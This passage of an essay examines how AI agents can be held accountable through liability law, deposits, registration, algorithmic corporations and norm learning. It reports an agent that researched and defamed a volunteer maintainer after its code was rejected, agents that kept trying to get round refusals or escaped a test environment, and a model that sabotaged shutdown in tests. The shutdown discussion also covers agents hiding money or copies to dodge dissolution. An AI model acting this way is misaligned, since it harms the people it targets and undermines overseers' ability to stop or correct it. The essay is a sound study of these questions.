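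There is no sign that the agent received any penalty. It met refusals during its research, and Albanese complained that it would not take no for an answer. But a refusal alone is not a sanction, because an agent that tries and fails to get round it is no worse off than one that never tried. If a developer rewards agents for finding the answer and never penalises them for ignoring a refusal, training will tend to favour agents that keep trying to get round refusals.

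### An agent that attacked a volunteer

OpenAI's name was attached to both of those incidents, but when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh's reputation in February 2026, nobody knew at first who was running it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The project requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the agent's submission as a matter of routine. The agent then looked into his past work and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, with some invented details.

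The maintainers had applied a published rule by excluding one contribution, which is a mild sanction. The agent responded by trying to sanction Shambaugh, who had enforced the rule, for breaking its own standard that projects should judge the code and not who wrote it. Matplotlib had never adopted that standard, so the agent was enforcing a private one. Even so, some of the criticism fell on Shambaugh. About a quarter of the comments that he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its post.

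Shambaugh knew what had happened but could not find anyone to hold responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could switch it off. Many of the agents on Moltbook also run on OpenClaw. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment.

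The operator's account, which Shambaugh published, shows how hard it would have been to trace the person responsible through the agent. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no developer could see everything the agent was doing. The operator denied ordering or reading the post, and mostly sent the agent short messages telling it to respond to people by itself. The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh puts the chance that it acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a person was only pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. The operator would deserve a different amount of blame in each case, but the accountability gap is the same in all three because nobody knows who the operator is.

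The operator faced few consequences. Shambaugh found some clues to the person's identity but kept them to himself because he thought a witch hunt would be unproductive. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, where it had submitted its code, then became inactive. The operator was free to start another agent under a different name.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, this one evidently did receive criticism. People replied to it on GitHub, and the operator told it to act more professionally. It posted an apology and, by Shambaugh's account, attacked nobody else, although it kept submitting code to other projects. Before the apology, it had published a second post listing what it had learned from the rejection, including that it should fight back against discrimination. The sanction had reached the agent, but the agent attributed it to prejudice instead of to matplotlib's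 rule. The file that defined its personality included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, which may have encouraged this. The agent could also edit that file, so a wrong lesson might have lasted.

### Is accountability sometimes impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, companies and software make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", at least while those arrangements stay the same. They call this *constitutive unaccountability*. To identify what produces it, they reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 of their own interviews from a broader project. Thirteen interviewees worked on technical matters, seven on law and seven on the social side of AI. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the group discussed the codes and arrived at 20 themes in nine categories.

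| Category | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | So many people, companies or sub-agents share the work that nobody answers for the result |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can apply a meaningful sanction to the actor that gets the blame |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building the system don't know them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain what the system did or trace it to a decision |
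| Moral incapacity | The actor lacks the capacities that moral accountability presupposes |
| Temporal rationalisation | The system acts too fast for people to oversee, or changes until the old safeguards no longer fit |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame to one another, to users or to the software |
| Ideological rationalisation | People present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
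| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed and profit take precedence over accountability |

*Sanction incapacity* bears most directly on whether agents can belong to a norm system. It covers three themes. The first is that an AI system has no legal personhood, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. The second is that it is a product, not a natural person. The third is the assertion, made without a reason, that nobody can sanction an AI system. This theme appeared in eight interview passages and in none of the papers. One engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail."

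Nguyen and colleagues also hold that sanction incapacity follows logically from moral incapacity, because sanctions cannot affect an actor that can't understand, experience or internalise consequences. But the berry learners came to obey through penalties that they presumably neither understood nor suffered from, so an agent can lack moral capacity and still respond to sanctions. The interviews show what practitioners believe about sanctioning software, but they don't test whether sanctioning software works.

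The paper tests its framework on the matplotlib incident, OpenClaw's documentation and a security analysis, and detects 17 of the 20 conditions. It cites the fact that the agent apologised and immediately went on submitting code elsewhere as evidence that the agent could not learn from consequences. But the agent's worst act was attacking Shambaugh, which it apparently didn't repeat, and other projects had their own rules about code from agents. The incident is weak evidence either way, because nobody could observe the agent for long and the criticism came together with an instruction from its operator.

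Other conditions in the case are easier to confirm. An OpenClaw agent has five layers of companies and volunteers behind it, and the software's licence disclaims liability. The person responsible also stayed hidden for over a week, so observers saw only an agent with a humanlike identity and had nobody else to blame. Earlier discussions of humanlike machines mostly assumed instead that people knew who the operator was and were tempted to blame the machine anyway.

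Most of these obstacles could be removed, however. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a continuum. A company can fix some of them today by naming a person responsible for a system. Others would require new law or different commercial incentives. Only a few, such as the inability of software to feel remorse, would remain after any reform. For those, they propose either shifting accountability to people, who would be liable regardless of fault, or restricting where such systems operate. They also acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case, so its result of 17 out of 20 is weak evidence about AI agents in general.

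### What current liability law covers

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that somebody's fault in connection with an AI system had harmed them. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, as Medsker and Virmani note.

The new EU Product Liability Directive, by contrast, is law. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for damage from a defective product. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally.

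The directive would have done little about the incidents of 2026, even if they had happened in Europe after that date. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not. The Medicare breach apparently injured no one and destroyed nothing. The directive does not cover harm to a reputation, such as Shambaugh's, and it exempts free software that people develop and supply outside commercial activity. A buyer who is two bolts short would have to rely on her contract with the shop. The directive is much more useful to someone injured by a defective robot or medical system.

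A manufacturer may also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law has removed this defence. The defence might sometimes cover an unforeseeable act by an agent.

In the United States, much of the relevant law is older than AI agents and varies from state to state. California is testing how far its general rules on business practices and public nuisance reach. It also has a more specific statute, AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a version of the argument Air Canada tried. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

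These laws therefore leave some victims without a practical remedy. If an agent defames someone and its operator is anonymous, the victim may have a good legal claim but nobody to sue. A victim who can find the operator may still be unable to prove that the operator was careless. For small losses, such as the price of two bolts, a lawsuit may cost more than it is worth even when the law is clear.

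### Are sanctions on people and firms enough?

There is a strong case for sanctioning only people and firms. They have money and reputations to lose, and they control the instructions, memory, weights and test environments that determine how agents behave. If a penalty makes OpenAI contain its agents properly, other companies are safer whether or not any agent can respond to a threat of punishment. It also avoids having to decide which of an agent's many copies committed an offence.

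The objection that nobody foresaw a particular act is weaker than it may seem because, as with the web shop's miscounted orders, it would be enough that some failure was likely, even if nobody could have predicted this one. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. CBS News reports that he also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs of agents escaping before the attack. If the state can prove this, its claim becomes much stronger.

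Liability without fault can influence a firm even when it could not have been expected to foresee the act. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of causing 50,000 in damage in a way nobody has imagined. The expected damage is 5,000 a month. Monitoring costs 3,000 a month and prevents 80 per cent of the damage. If the firm has to pay for all the damage, monitoring cuts its expected payments by 4,000, so it will monitor. If victims have to prove fault and succeed only half the time, monitoring cuts those payments by only 2,000, and the firm does better not to monitor.

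The firm needs only a rough idea of how often its agents cause harm, and past incidents can provide one. An entirely new kind of agent may have no such record. Liability would still compensate victims, but the firm would have little basis for deciding how much to spend on precautions. Liability might also discourage developers from offering some useful agents, particularly small developers who couldn't afford a single large claim.

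Sanctions on the operator don't work if nobody can find the operator. The chance of a sanction is close to zero, so raising the penalty makes no difference. Pursuing the developer may not help either, since MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several developers. Holding volunteers liable for free software would also burden many people whose users did nothing wrong. Medsker and Virmani want each deployment to have a designated legal person who answers for it. That is feasible for a hospital or an airline, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous will not accept that role.

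Platforms could refuse agents that have no identifiable person behind them. This would shift the burden onto honest operators who prefer to remain anonymous, much as Friedman and Resnick's newcomers bear a burden because others can't tell them apart from cheats. Somebody would also have to check that each agent has such a person. Matplotlib already required human involvement, and Shambaugh, a volunteer, had to enforce the rule and deal with the agent's response.

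## Would giving AI agents something to lose make them punishable?

After the AI agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, Scott Shambaugh had nobody to sue. The agent's operator was anonymous, and the agent itself owned nothing and had no standing in any court. Some lawyers and AI researchers want to give agents money or legal duties of their own, so that a court would have something to take away. Taking an agent's money could compensate a victim, but it would deter the agent only if the prospect of losing money changed its behavior.

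### Duties without full personhood

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society attaches to something because doing so is useful. The bundle consists of duties the person owes to others and duties others owe to the person, which are better known as rights. A society can assign some of these obligations without the others. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom had made the same point about property. For example, someone may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. An AI agent could likewise have the power to sign contracts and a duty to pay for damage without being able to vote, and without anyone first deciding whether it is conscious.

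The agent would need an address, meaning a registered name or cryptographic identifier that lets others find it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Leibo and colleagues treat the agent as the persistent combination of history, data, tools and connecting software. They assume that the companies behind the underlying models are already separately accountable for those models.

Leibo and colleagues cite maritime law as one precedent. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies, so the law lets a claimant proceed against the vessel itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owners don't appear and settle the claim, sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. None of this requires anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its core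 software.

The comparison with ships works better for compensation than for deterrence. The threat of a court sale can't change a ship's behaviour, although it may lead the owner to hire a better captain. Arresting a ship is also effective because there is only one of it and it is worth money. A court that seizes one copy of an agent's software may leave others running elsewhere, and software that anyone can download would fetch nothing at auction. A court would do better to seize something the agent can't copy, such as money or a licence to trade.

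Other legal persons have quite different rights and duties. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in a law that recognises it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. The river's status mostly concerns what people owe to it, unlike the ship's, which concerns what a claimant can recover.

Roman law offers a model for agents that do have an identifiable owner. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to use in business on the owner's behalf. The owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", which would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it trades. If the operator of the linen shop had to put 5,000 into such a fund, buyers would know they could recover up to that amount.

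### Registering agents

Medsker and Virmani favour a simpler rule, that every agent should have a responsible person or company. Leibo and colleagues expect that rule to fail often. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner dies, and other owners may hide behind anonymous companies. Even an owner who comes forward may argue that he neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Leibo and colleagues credit this last point to Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the boycott model, and Andrew Koh.

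Hadfield and Koh suggested in 2025 that some agents should have to register as legal persons. Leibo and colleagues sketch how this might work. A registrar would check the operator's identity and the agent's code, and might also require a deposit, before issuing a certificate that the agent would need to do business. A court could cancel the certificate and seize the deposit. Other agents would then have to refuse to deal with the offender or risk sanctions themselves, and companies that run the best models could refuse to serve it. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender and left the punishment to ordinary people.

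In an alternative version, a registrar accepts an agent only if another party agrees to supervise it. If the agent does harm, its supervisor receives a milder penalty, and later agents from the same creator face closer scrutiny. This makes it harder to start again under a new name, because someone must risk their own standing to vouch for the newcomer. But a supervisor may be penalized for harm it had no realistic way to prevent.

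Both versions are hard to apply to owners who, like MJ Rathbun's, want to stay anonymous. Registration might still have helped in that case if GitHub or the model providers had refused agents without a certificate. But an operator who runs a downloaded model on their own computer needs no provider, so some unregistered agents could still run on whatever models their operators could get.

### How large must a deposit be?

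Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that giving AI systems rights such as property would make them easier to deter. As Leibo and colleagues summarise the argument, threatening a system that owns nothing is pointless because it has nothing to lose. Once it owns property, the threat of losing that property can deter it, as it does people and firms.

The deterrence condition gives the size of the loss. Suppose that an act of misconduct gains 1,000 and that somebody detects it 20 per cent of the time. If detection means losing a deposit *D*, the threat deters when

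0.2 × *D* > 1,000

so the deposit must exceed 5,000. If the offender also has to return the gain when caught, it keeps the 1,000 only 80 per cent of the time, and a deposit above 4,000 is enough.

Better detection reduces the deposit needed to deter an offence. If the offender keeps a gain of 1,000 even when caught, the deposit must exceed 20,000 when the chance of detection is 5 per cent, but only 2,000 when it is 50 per cent. Honest agents need deposits too, so poor detection raises their costs. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, tying up 20,000 costs 1,600 a year, compared with 160 for 2,000.

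A deposit that deters one offence may not deter a series of them. Suppose an agent can commit ten such offences before anyone checks, each with a separate 20 per cent chance of detection, and loses the whole deposit if any of them comes to light. The chance of at least one detection is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

and the total gain is 10,000, so the deposit must now exceed about 11,200. An agent that expects to lose everything for a first offence also has no further reason to avoid a second. Taking the deposit in stages would preserve a reason to stop, and Ostrom's research on shared resources found that communities with penalties of varying severity tended to manage better.

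Leibo and colleagues offer insurance as an alternative to registered capital. The buyer gets her money either way, but the two differ as deterrents because an insurer pays for the agent's misconduct. The agent then has something to lose only if it expects the insurer to raise its premium or refuse to cover it in future.

### What the sum assumes about an agent's goals

The calculation treats the 1,000 and the 5,000 as amounts of the same thing, but for an agent they are comparable only to the extent that money helps it achieve its goal. An agent instructed to run a profitable shop for years needs the 5,000 to buy linen, while one instructed to send a single consignment by Friday and then stop has no use for the money after that. If cheating were the only way to meet the deadline, no deposit would be large enough to deter the second agent.

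The agent must also know about the deposit and weigh the possible loss sensibly. People can usually do this, but most of the small models in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum games failed to. More capable models may do much better, but an agent that has money won't necessarily protect it.

The loss must also stay with the agent. If the operator refills the fund after every penalty, the agent is no worse off, and the court has in effect fined the operator. Any improvement then comes from deterring the operator, as an ordinary fine would, except that the money was set aside in advance. Similarly, losing a deposit that the agent can never spend sets it back only if it has to find another 5,000 before it can trade again, in which case the threat is the loss of its licence.

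### How an A-corp counts its members

Salib and Goldstein have since worked with the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel on who or what should own the money. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, free models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents contact the homeowner because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can identify the AI agent that authorised the connection.

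Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks for the law. *Thin identity* means linking an agent's act to a responsible human. *Thick identity* means sorting AI copies, models and conversations into units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that chose the act.

An example with identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identity. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, they work as a single agent. Anna can then confess to everything and give Betty her money while Betty carries on with their plans, so deterring them requires punishing both.

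They argue for sanctioning agents as well as people by analogy with ordinary employment. A shop can't watch every employee all the time, so a law that punished only the shop when an employee killed somebody would miss the best chance to prevent the killing, which is the employee's own choice. The analogy is only partial, because an employer can't rewrite an employee's character overnight. But an operator can't review every decision without losing most of the benefit of using an agent, so some gap in control will remain.

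The proposed solution is the *A-corp*, or algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits. A public record would name its owners, which would address thin identity. AI systems could act for the company only with a digital credential, and the system that held the master key could issue narrower permissions to others.

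In the linen shop, the A-corp would own the stock and the bank account. The managing instance might let one instance read the stock records, another print shipping labels and a third spend up to 100 on packaging. If one of them uses its permission to ship eight bolts instead of ten, the short delivery is legally the A-corp's act, and the A-corp can't avoid liability by arguing that a subordinate exceeded its authority. The buyer recovers her money from the A-corp's account, and a hundred other shops using the same model weights lose nothing.

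Any instance that acts with the A-corp's credential acts as the A-corp, so nobody has to examine the instances' goals to decide which of them belong together. Arbel and colleagues argue that the group of instances that share goals will come to match this legal boundary, because almost any goal requires money and computing power. The managing instance therefore has reason to give broad powers only to instances it trusts to use the company's resources as it would.

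An instance can't always safely share the master key with an exact copy of itself. Sharing is safe if the instance wants users to get help, whoever provides it. But if it wants to be the one that helps, its copy is a rival, because the copy wants the same for itself. Instances whose tasks partly conflict can still cooperate by limiting what they let each other do. For example, an instance told to book a flight to Istanbul might let one told to book a flight to Copenhagen compare taxis to the airport, but not buy tickets.

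Managers will sometimes misjudge whom to trust, and Arbel and colleagues rely on competition to correct this. If the instances in an A-corp have conflicting goals, they will race to spend its money until it can no longer pay for computing power. The A-corps that survive should then be those whose members, or at least managers, pursue compatible goals.

This avoids a philosophical problem that might otherwise hold up the law for decades. But it is still a prediction by analogy with human firms, and competition removes companies that run out of money, which are not necessarily the ones that do harm. An A-corp with one clear aim would do well if it was good at cheating undetected. So would a human firm, so courts would still have to detect misconduct often enough for the penalties to matter.

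The legal boundary could also be too narrow. Suppose that copies of an AI with the same goals run two A-corps, one with large savings and one with almost nothing. The poor one can take all the legal risks, because bankrupting it would barely set back their shared goals. The twins Anna and Betty raised the same problem. Arbel and colleagues expect the price of registering and funding each company to limit the number of A-corps. They also want courts to hold the owners of underfunded companies liable. A minimum deposit would help too, if losing it would be enough to deter the company.

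### Would an agent mind losing money?

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that legal penalties will work on AI agents as they do on people. By default, agents do not explicitly value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or imprisonment would deter them. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever their programmers tell them to, which may have nothing to do with money.

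Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent needn't value money for its own sake, as long as it recognises that it will achieve less without money. They have put a simulation online that lets sceptics see how language models respond when legal penalties change. The reply is fairly convincing for a capable agent with a long-term goal, but much less so for one that has a single task to finish. The online simulation also doesn't replace a controlled test of how agents behave at work.

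Penalties also do little to prevent harm from incompetence. Kolt points out that human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, whereas AI agents often do harm because they can't handle an unfamiliar task. The linen shop's agent counted two bolts already reserved for someone else, and it could have made the same mistake with 5,000 at stake. A deposit might lead a careful agent to count twice or ask for help, but only if it realises it could be wrong.

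Developers who respond by making agents care about money may create a new problem. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that an agent with an interest in its own resources would have conflicts of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. The law of agency exists to control such conflicts in human agents. To protect its own 5,000, a shop's agent might turn down a risky order that its operator would have accepted, or hide a mistake from him.

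An A-corp reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. The owner and the managing instance both lose when the company pays damages, but Arbel and colleagues expect managers to pay some subordinate AI systems by letting them spend a little of the company's money on their own goals. An owner may not welcome that, especially since he can't be sure what those goals are.

Money also makes an agent more capable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an agent with payment details could hire people through freelance websites such as Fiverr and Upwork. These people might carry out parts of a crime without knowing it. An agent with its own account would therefore have more to lose and more ways to do harm. This is a reason to prefer a deposit held by the registrar to a balance the agent can spend.

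### A reason to resist shutdown

Giving an agent freedom is more dangerous than giving it money. Kolt warns that an agent that values its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, and switching an agent off is one of the main ways to stop it doing harm.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests even though nobody meant to give them such a value. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that at least some models act as though a copy's survival matters.

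Arbel and colleagues think that A-corps could make shutdown less of a threat. If one instance stops, the company keeps its property and contracts, and another instance can continue the work. They expect companies to do better when their members care about the company's survival, but acknowledge that an instance might still care about its own.

But a court would sometimes have to bankrupt or dissolve an A-corp, and its members would have the most reason to resist those sanctions. They might move money out of reach or keep copies running outside the company. Arbel and colleagues answer that a copy without money or computing power can do very little, so escaping would leave it worse off. That helps only if agents can't easily get either outside the official system. An agent with more to lose therefore responds more to the threat of a sanction, but also has more reason to obstruct the sanction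 when it comes.

A temporary suspension or a partial fine would create less of this problem than dissolution, because the agent would keep something by cooperating. It would also give the agent a chance to reform.

### Who else would bear the penalty?

Krook objects to punishing agents because a user can easily replace a banned account, and banning the whole model penalises blameless instances. The same problems made the web shop hard to boycott. Krook thinks fining an A-corp might help, because it could bankrupt the whole group of agents at once, but he sees enough remaining gaps to want users to be liable as well.

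A deposit makes it more expensive for an agent to take on a new identity, provided that the registrar doesn't return the money too soon. If buyers take up to three months to complain, an agent that leaves the market should have to wait at least three months for its deposit. Otherwise it could ship a hundred short orders, close its account and use the same 5,000 to open another.

Krook also mentions a possible entry procedure in which an agent would identify itself and its owner, then read about the punishments earlier offenders received. This would at least put information about sanctions into the agent's context before it acted. It is an open question, as in the public goods experiments, whether the agent would then behave better.

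Punishing agents could also shield people from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that legal personhood for AI could protect those who make and use it in this way. A fund like the Roman one could have this effect. Suppose customers face a 20 per cent chance of losing 50,000, and the operator can cut that chance to 10 per cent by spending 3,000 on checks. If he is liable for the full loss, he pays for the checks because they save him 5,000 on average. But they save him only 500 on average if his liability is limited to a fund of 5,000, so he doesn't buy them. If the loss then occurs, the fund leaves customers 45,000 short.

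Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. Owners would still lose what they had invested. Courts could also hold them personally liable if they gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Limited liability would not protect a person who ordered the wrongdoing. If these exceptions proved too weak, Arbel and colleagues would accept broader or even unlimited liability for owners.

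Another option is to pay victims from the deposit first and hold the operator liable for the rest. The deposit would then no longer limit the operator's liability, but the operator would also lose its reason to post one voluntarily, so a government or platform would have to require it.

In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argued that punishing AI systems could have some benefits, such as deterrence, but would require radical changes to the law and might have significant drawbacks. They therefore preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with broader civil liability. Krook similarly focuses mostly on users, developers and the people whom agents hire.

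Their argument is persuasive against putting agents on trial, which would require courts to decide what counts as a guilty mind in software. It is weaker against deposits, since a registrar can keep a deposit after a proven short delivery without deciding what the agent intended. A deposit could also compensate victims when nobody can identify the agent's operator, but only if somebody had required the deposit before letting the agent trade.

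### What current law allows

The law generally treats an AI system as software or property, as Krook explains, so an agent can't currently own money that a court could take from it. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested a category of "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage, but the resolution was a recommendation and did not create such a status.

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, requires corporate directors to be human, according to Arbel and colleagues, although companies there can use AI to help with their decisions. A full A-corp would therefore need new legislation in at least some places.

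A deposit scheme can work even if the agent isn't a person. An online marketplace could require every shop that uses an agent to deposit 5,000, under a contract that lets the marketplace keep the money if the shop is proven to have delivered less than a customer ordered. The marketplace could also show the agent the remaining balance before each order. The shop would still own the deposit, but an agent instructed to keep the shop in business would have to take the possible loss into account.

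## Can AI agents keep norms without being open to sanction?

A deposit deters an agent only if the agent acts to keep it. A developer could instead try to build an agent that follows norms whether or not it has anything to lose. People have to deter one another because they can't choose what their neighbours want, but developers have some control over what an agent pursues. If they can build in compliance, a community might be able to admit agents that it has no way to punish.

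Such an agent would still have to find out what the norms are, and most communities don't hand newcomers a list.

### Inferring a norm from restraint

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that work out norms by watching what others refrain from doing. If a hungry agent walks past a ripe apple on a neighbour's land, one possible reason is that a rule forbids taking it.

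They start from a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act in a shared world, their actions together change its state, and each collects its own reward. To this they add a list of possible norms. Each agent holds a probability for every norm on the list, and assumes that the others know the norms in force and mostly follow them. An agent then tries to maximise

*R*′ = *R* − Σ *P*(*n*) × *C*(*n*) × *v*(*n*)

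where *R* is its ordinary reward and the sum runs over the possible norms. *P*(*n*) is the agent's current belief that norm *n* is in force, *C*(*n*) is a built-in cost of violating it, and *v*(*n*) is 1 if the agent's conduct violates the norm and 0 if not. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call the result a *norm-augmented Markov game*.

For a single norm, the agent multiplies its loss, *C*, by the probability *P* that the norm exists, and holds back when the result is greater than what it would gain by the violation. So it makes no difference whether anybody is watching. The deterrence condition looks similar, but it uses the probability of a sanction, such as the chance that buyers would boycott the linen seller.

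A simplified example with the study's own settings shows how the belief changes. An apple is worth 1, the built-in cost of a violation is also 1, and the learner starts with a belief of 5 per cent in each norm. Suppose that another agent can either take a neighbour's apple or walk past it, and ignore everything that happens later. The learner assumes that others usually choose the better action but not always, with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the value of each action. Without a norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the chance of walking past is

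1 / (1 + *e*) ≈ 0.27

With a norm, the violation cost cancels out the apple's value, so both actions are worth 0 and the chance of walking past is 0.5, compared with 0.27 without a norm. Each time the learner sees somebody walk past, the odds that the norm exists therefore rise by a factor of 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86.

The learner's belief rises from 5 to 9 per cent after one such sighting, to 54 per cent after five and to 96 per cent after ten. In one version of the design, an agent starts complying once its belief reaches 95 per cent. If it then sees a single theft, its belief falls to 94.7 per cent and it stops complying until it sees more restraint.

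### What the agents learned and forgot

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, agents eat apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some agents look like cleaners and some like farmers, and each has its own territory. The experienced agents practise up to five norms. One obliges cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted, and another obliges farmers to pay them. No agent punishes another. The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

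A newcomer placed among three experienced agents had 300 time steps to learn. When the others practised all five norms, it acquired 83 per cent of them. Trial-and-error learners need millions of steps, but unlike them, this newcomer had a list of 68 possible norms to choose from and a reasonably accurate model of the world, and it could see everything the others did.

The newcomer also came to believe in many rules that did not exist. Only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real, and the figure fell to 6 per cent when the others practised a single norm. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and newcomers concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. The newcomer also doubted a real rule, the farmers'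 duty to pay their cleaners. Its belief in that duty averaged only 40 per cent, because farmers had to chase their cleaners to pay them and often failed.

Prohibitions passed easily from one generation to the next. In groups of six whose members died and were replaced by newcomers, the rule against taking too many apples survived with lifespans of only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. A newcomer had few agents in its own role to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which left others with less evidence that the duty existed.

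Groups of three learners with no experienced members also came to agree on norms, again without sanctions. Many were pointless, including one of the ten most common, which forbade moving while facing east. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the built-in cost, which makes an agent keep any norm it believes in, useful or not.

These experiments show that simulated agents can keep norms without fear of punishment if a designer makes violations undesirable to them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write that designers can often give machines a motive to comply, but that sanctions still matter when nobody controls the other agents' motives. They also point out that a sanction both gives agents a motive to comply and is evidence that a norm exists.

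### Two reasons to care about sanctions anyway

Sanctions also give evidence of which norms are in force, which is useful even to an agent that doesn't fear them. In the apple example, a theft counts only as evidence against the norm. Suppose instead that onlookers protest at 60 per cent of thefts if the norm is in force, and at 5 per cent, through some misunderstanding, if it isn't. A protest then multiplies the odds that the norm is in force by 12. A single theft followed by a protest would raise the newcomer's belief in the norm from 5 to 30 per cent, more than three sightings of restraint could. The lack of a protest is also evidence. If somebody moved while the river was filthy and nobody objected, the newcomer would have reason to drop that rule.

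The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that an operator can't write instructions for every situation, and that the laws and norms that might fill the gaps have gaps of their own, which courts and communities fill as cases arise. In one of its examples, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier, perhaps for unfair labour practices, or perhaps because the supplier opposed the official's re-election. A fixed set of rules may not settle what the agent should do, and the community's answer may change, so the agent has to keep track of how others respond to conduct like this.

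The essay distinguishes this skill, normative competence, from normative compliance. An agent is competent if it does nearly as well as one that knew the norms and the likely sanctions from the start. It is compliant if it commits few sanctionable acts, whether or not anyone would have punished them. A skilled cheat could therefore be highly competent without being at all compliant, while an agent with built-in scruples but a poor grasp of local norms could mean well and still keep giving offence.

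The evidence for this first claim is moderate. The essay sets out a research agenda and has no experiments. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers learned most of the real norms without seeing any sanctions, so sanctions aren't always necessary. But those norms never changed, and the newcomers also inferred many false ones, as an agent can when it sees only conduct. The strongest language model in Li and colleagues' tests with made-up rules also learned mainly from its own violations.

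The essay's second claim is that agents must help to enforce norms, so that cheats can't simply turn to indifferent trading partners. A fairly small share of such partners could be enough to tempt the linen seller, who stood to save 60 by cheating and to lose an expected 72 through boycotts. If a share *s* of his trade comes through agents that never boycott, his expected loss is

72 × (1 − *s*)

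which falls below 60 once *s* is more than a sixth. The agents in this example may be scrupulously honest themselves. They still make cheating profitable for him.

This claim rests on theory alone. The size of the effect would depend on how many human punishers the agents replace and on whether platforms or courts make up for the lost punishment. An agent could satisfy either this claim or the first without satisfying the other. This claim also doesn't require agents to be punishable. A developer could give an agent a norm of refusing to deal with cheats. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's list of 68 norms includes a duty to sanction violators, although they did not test it separately.

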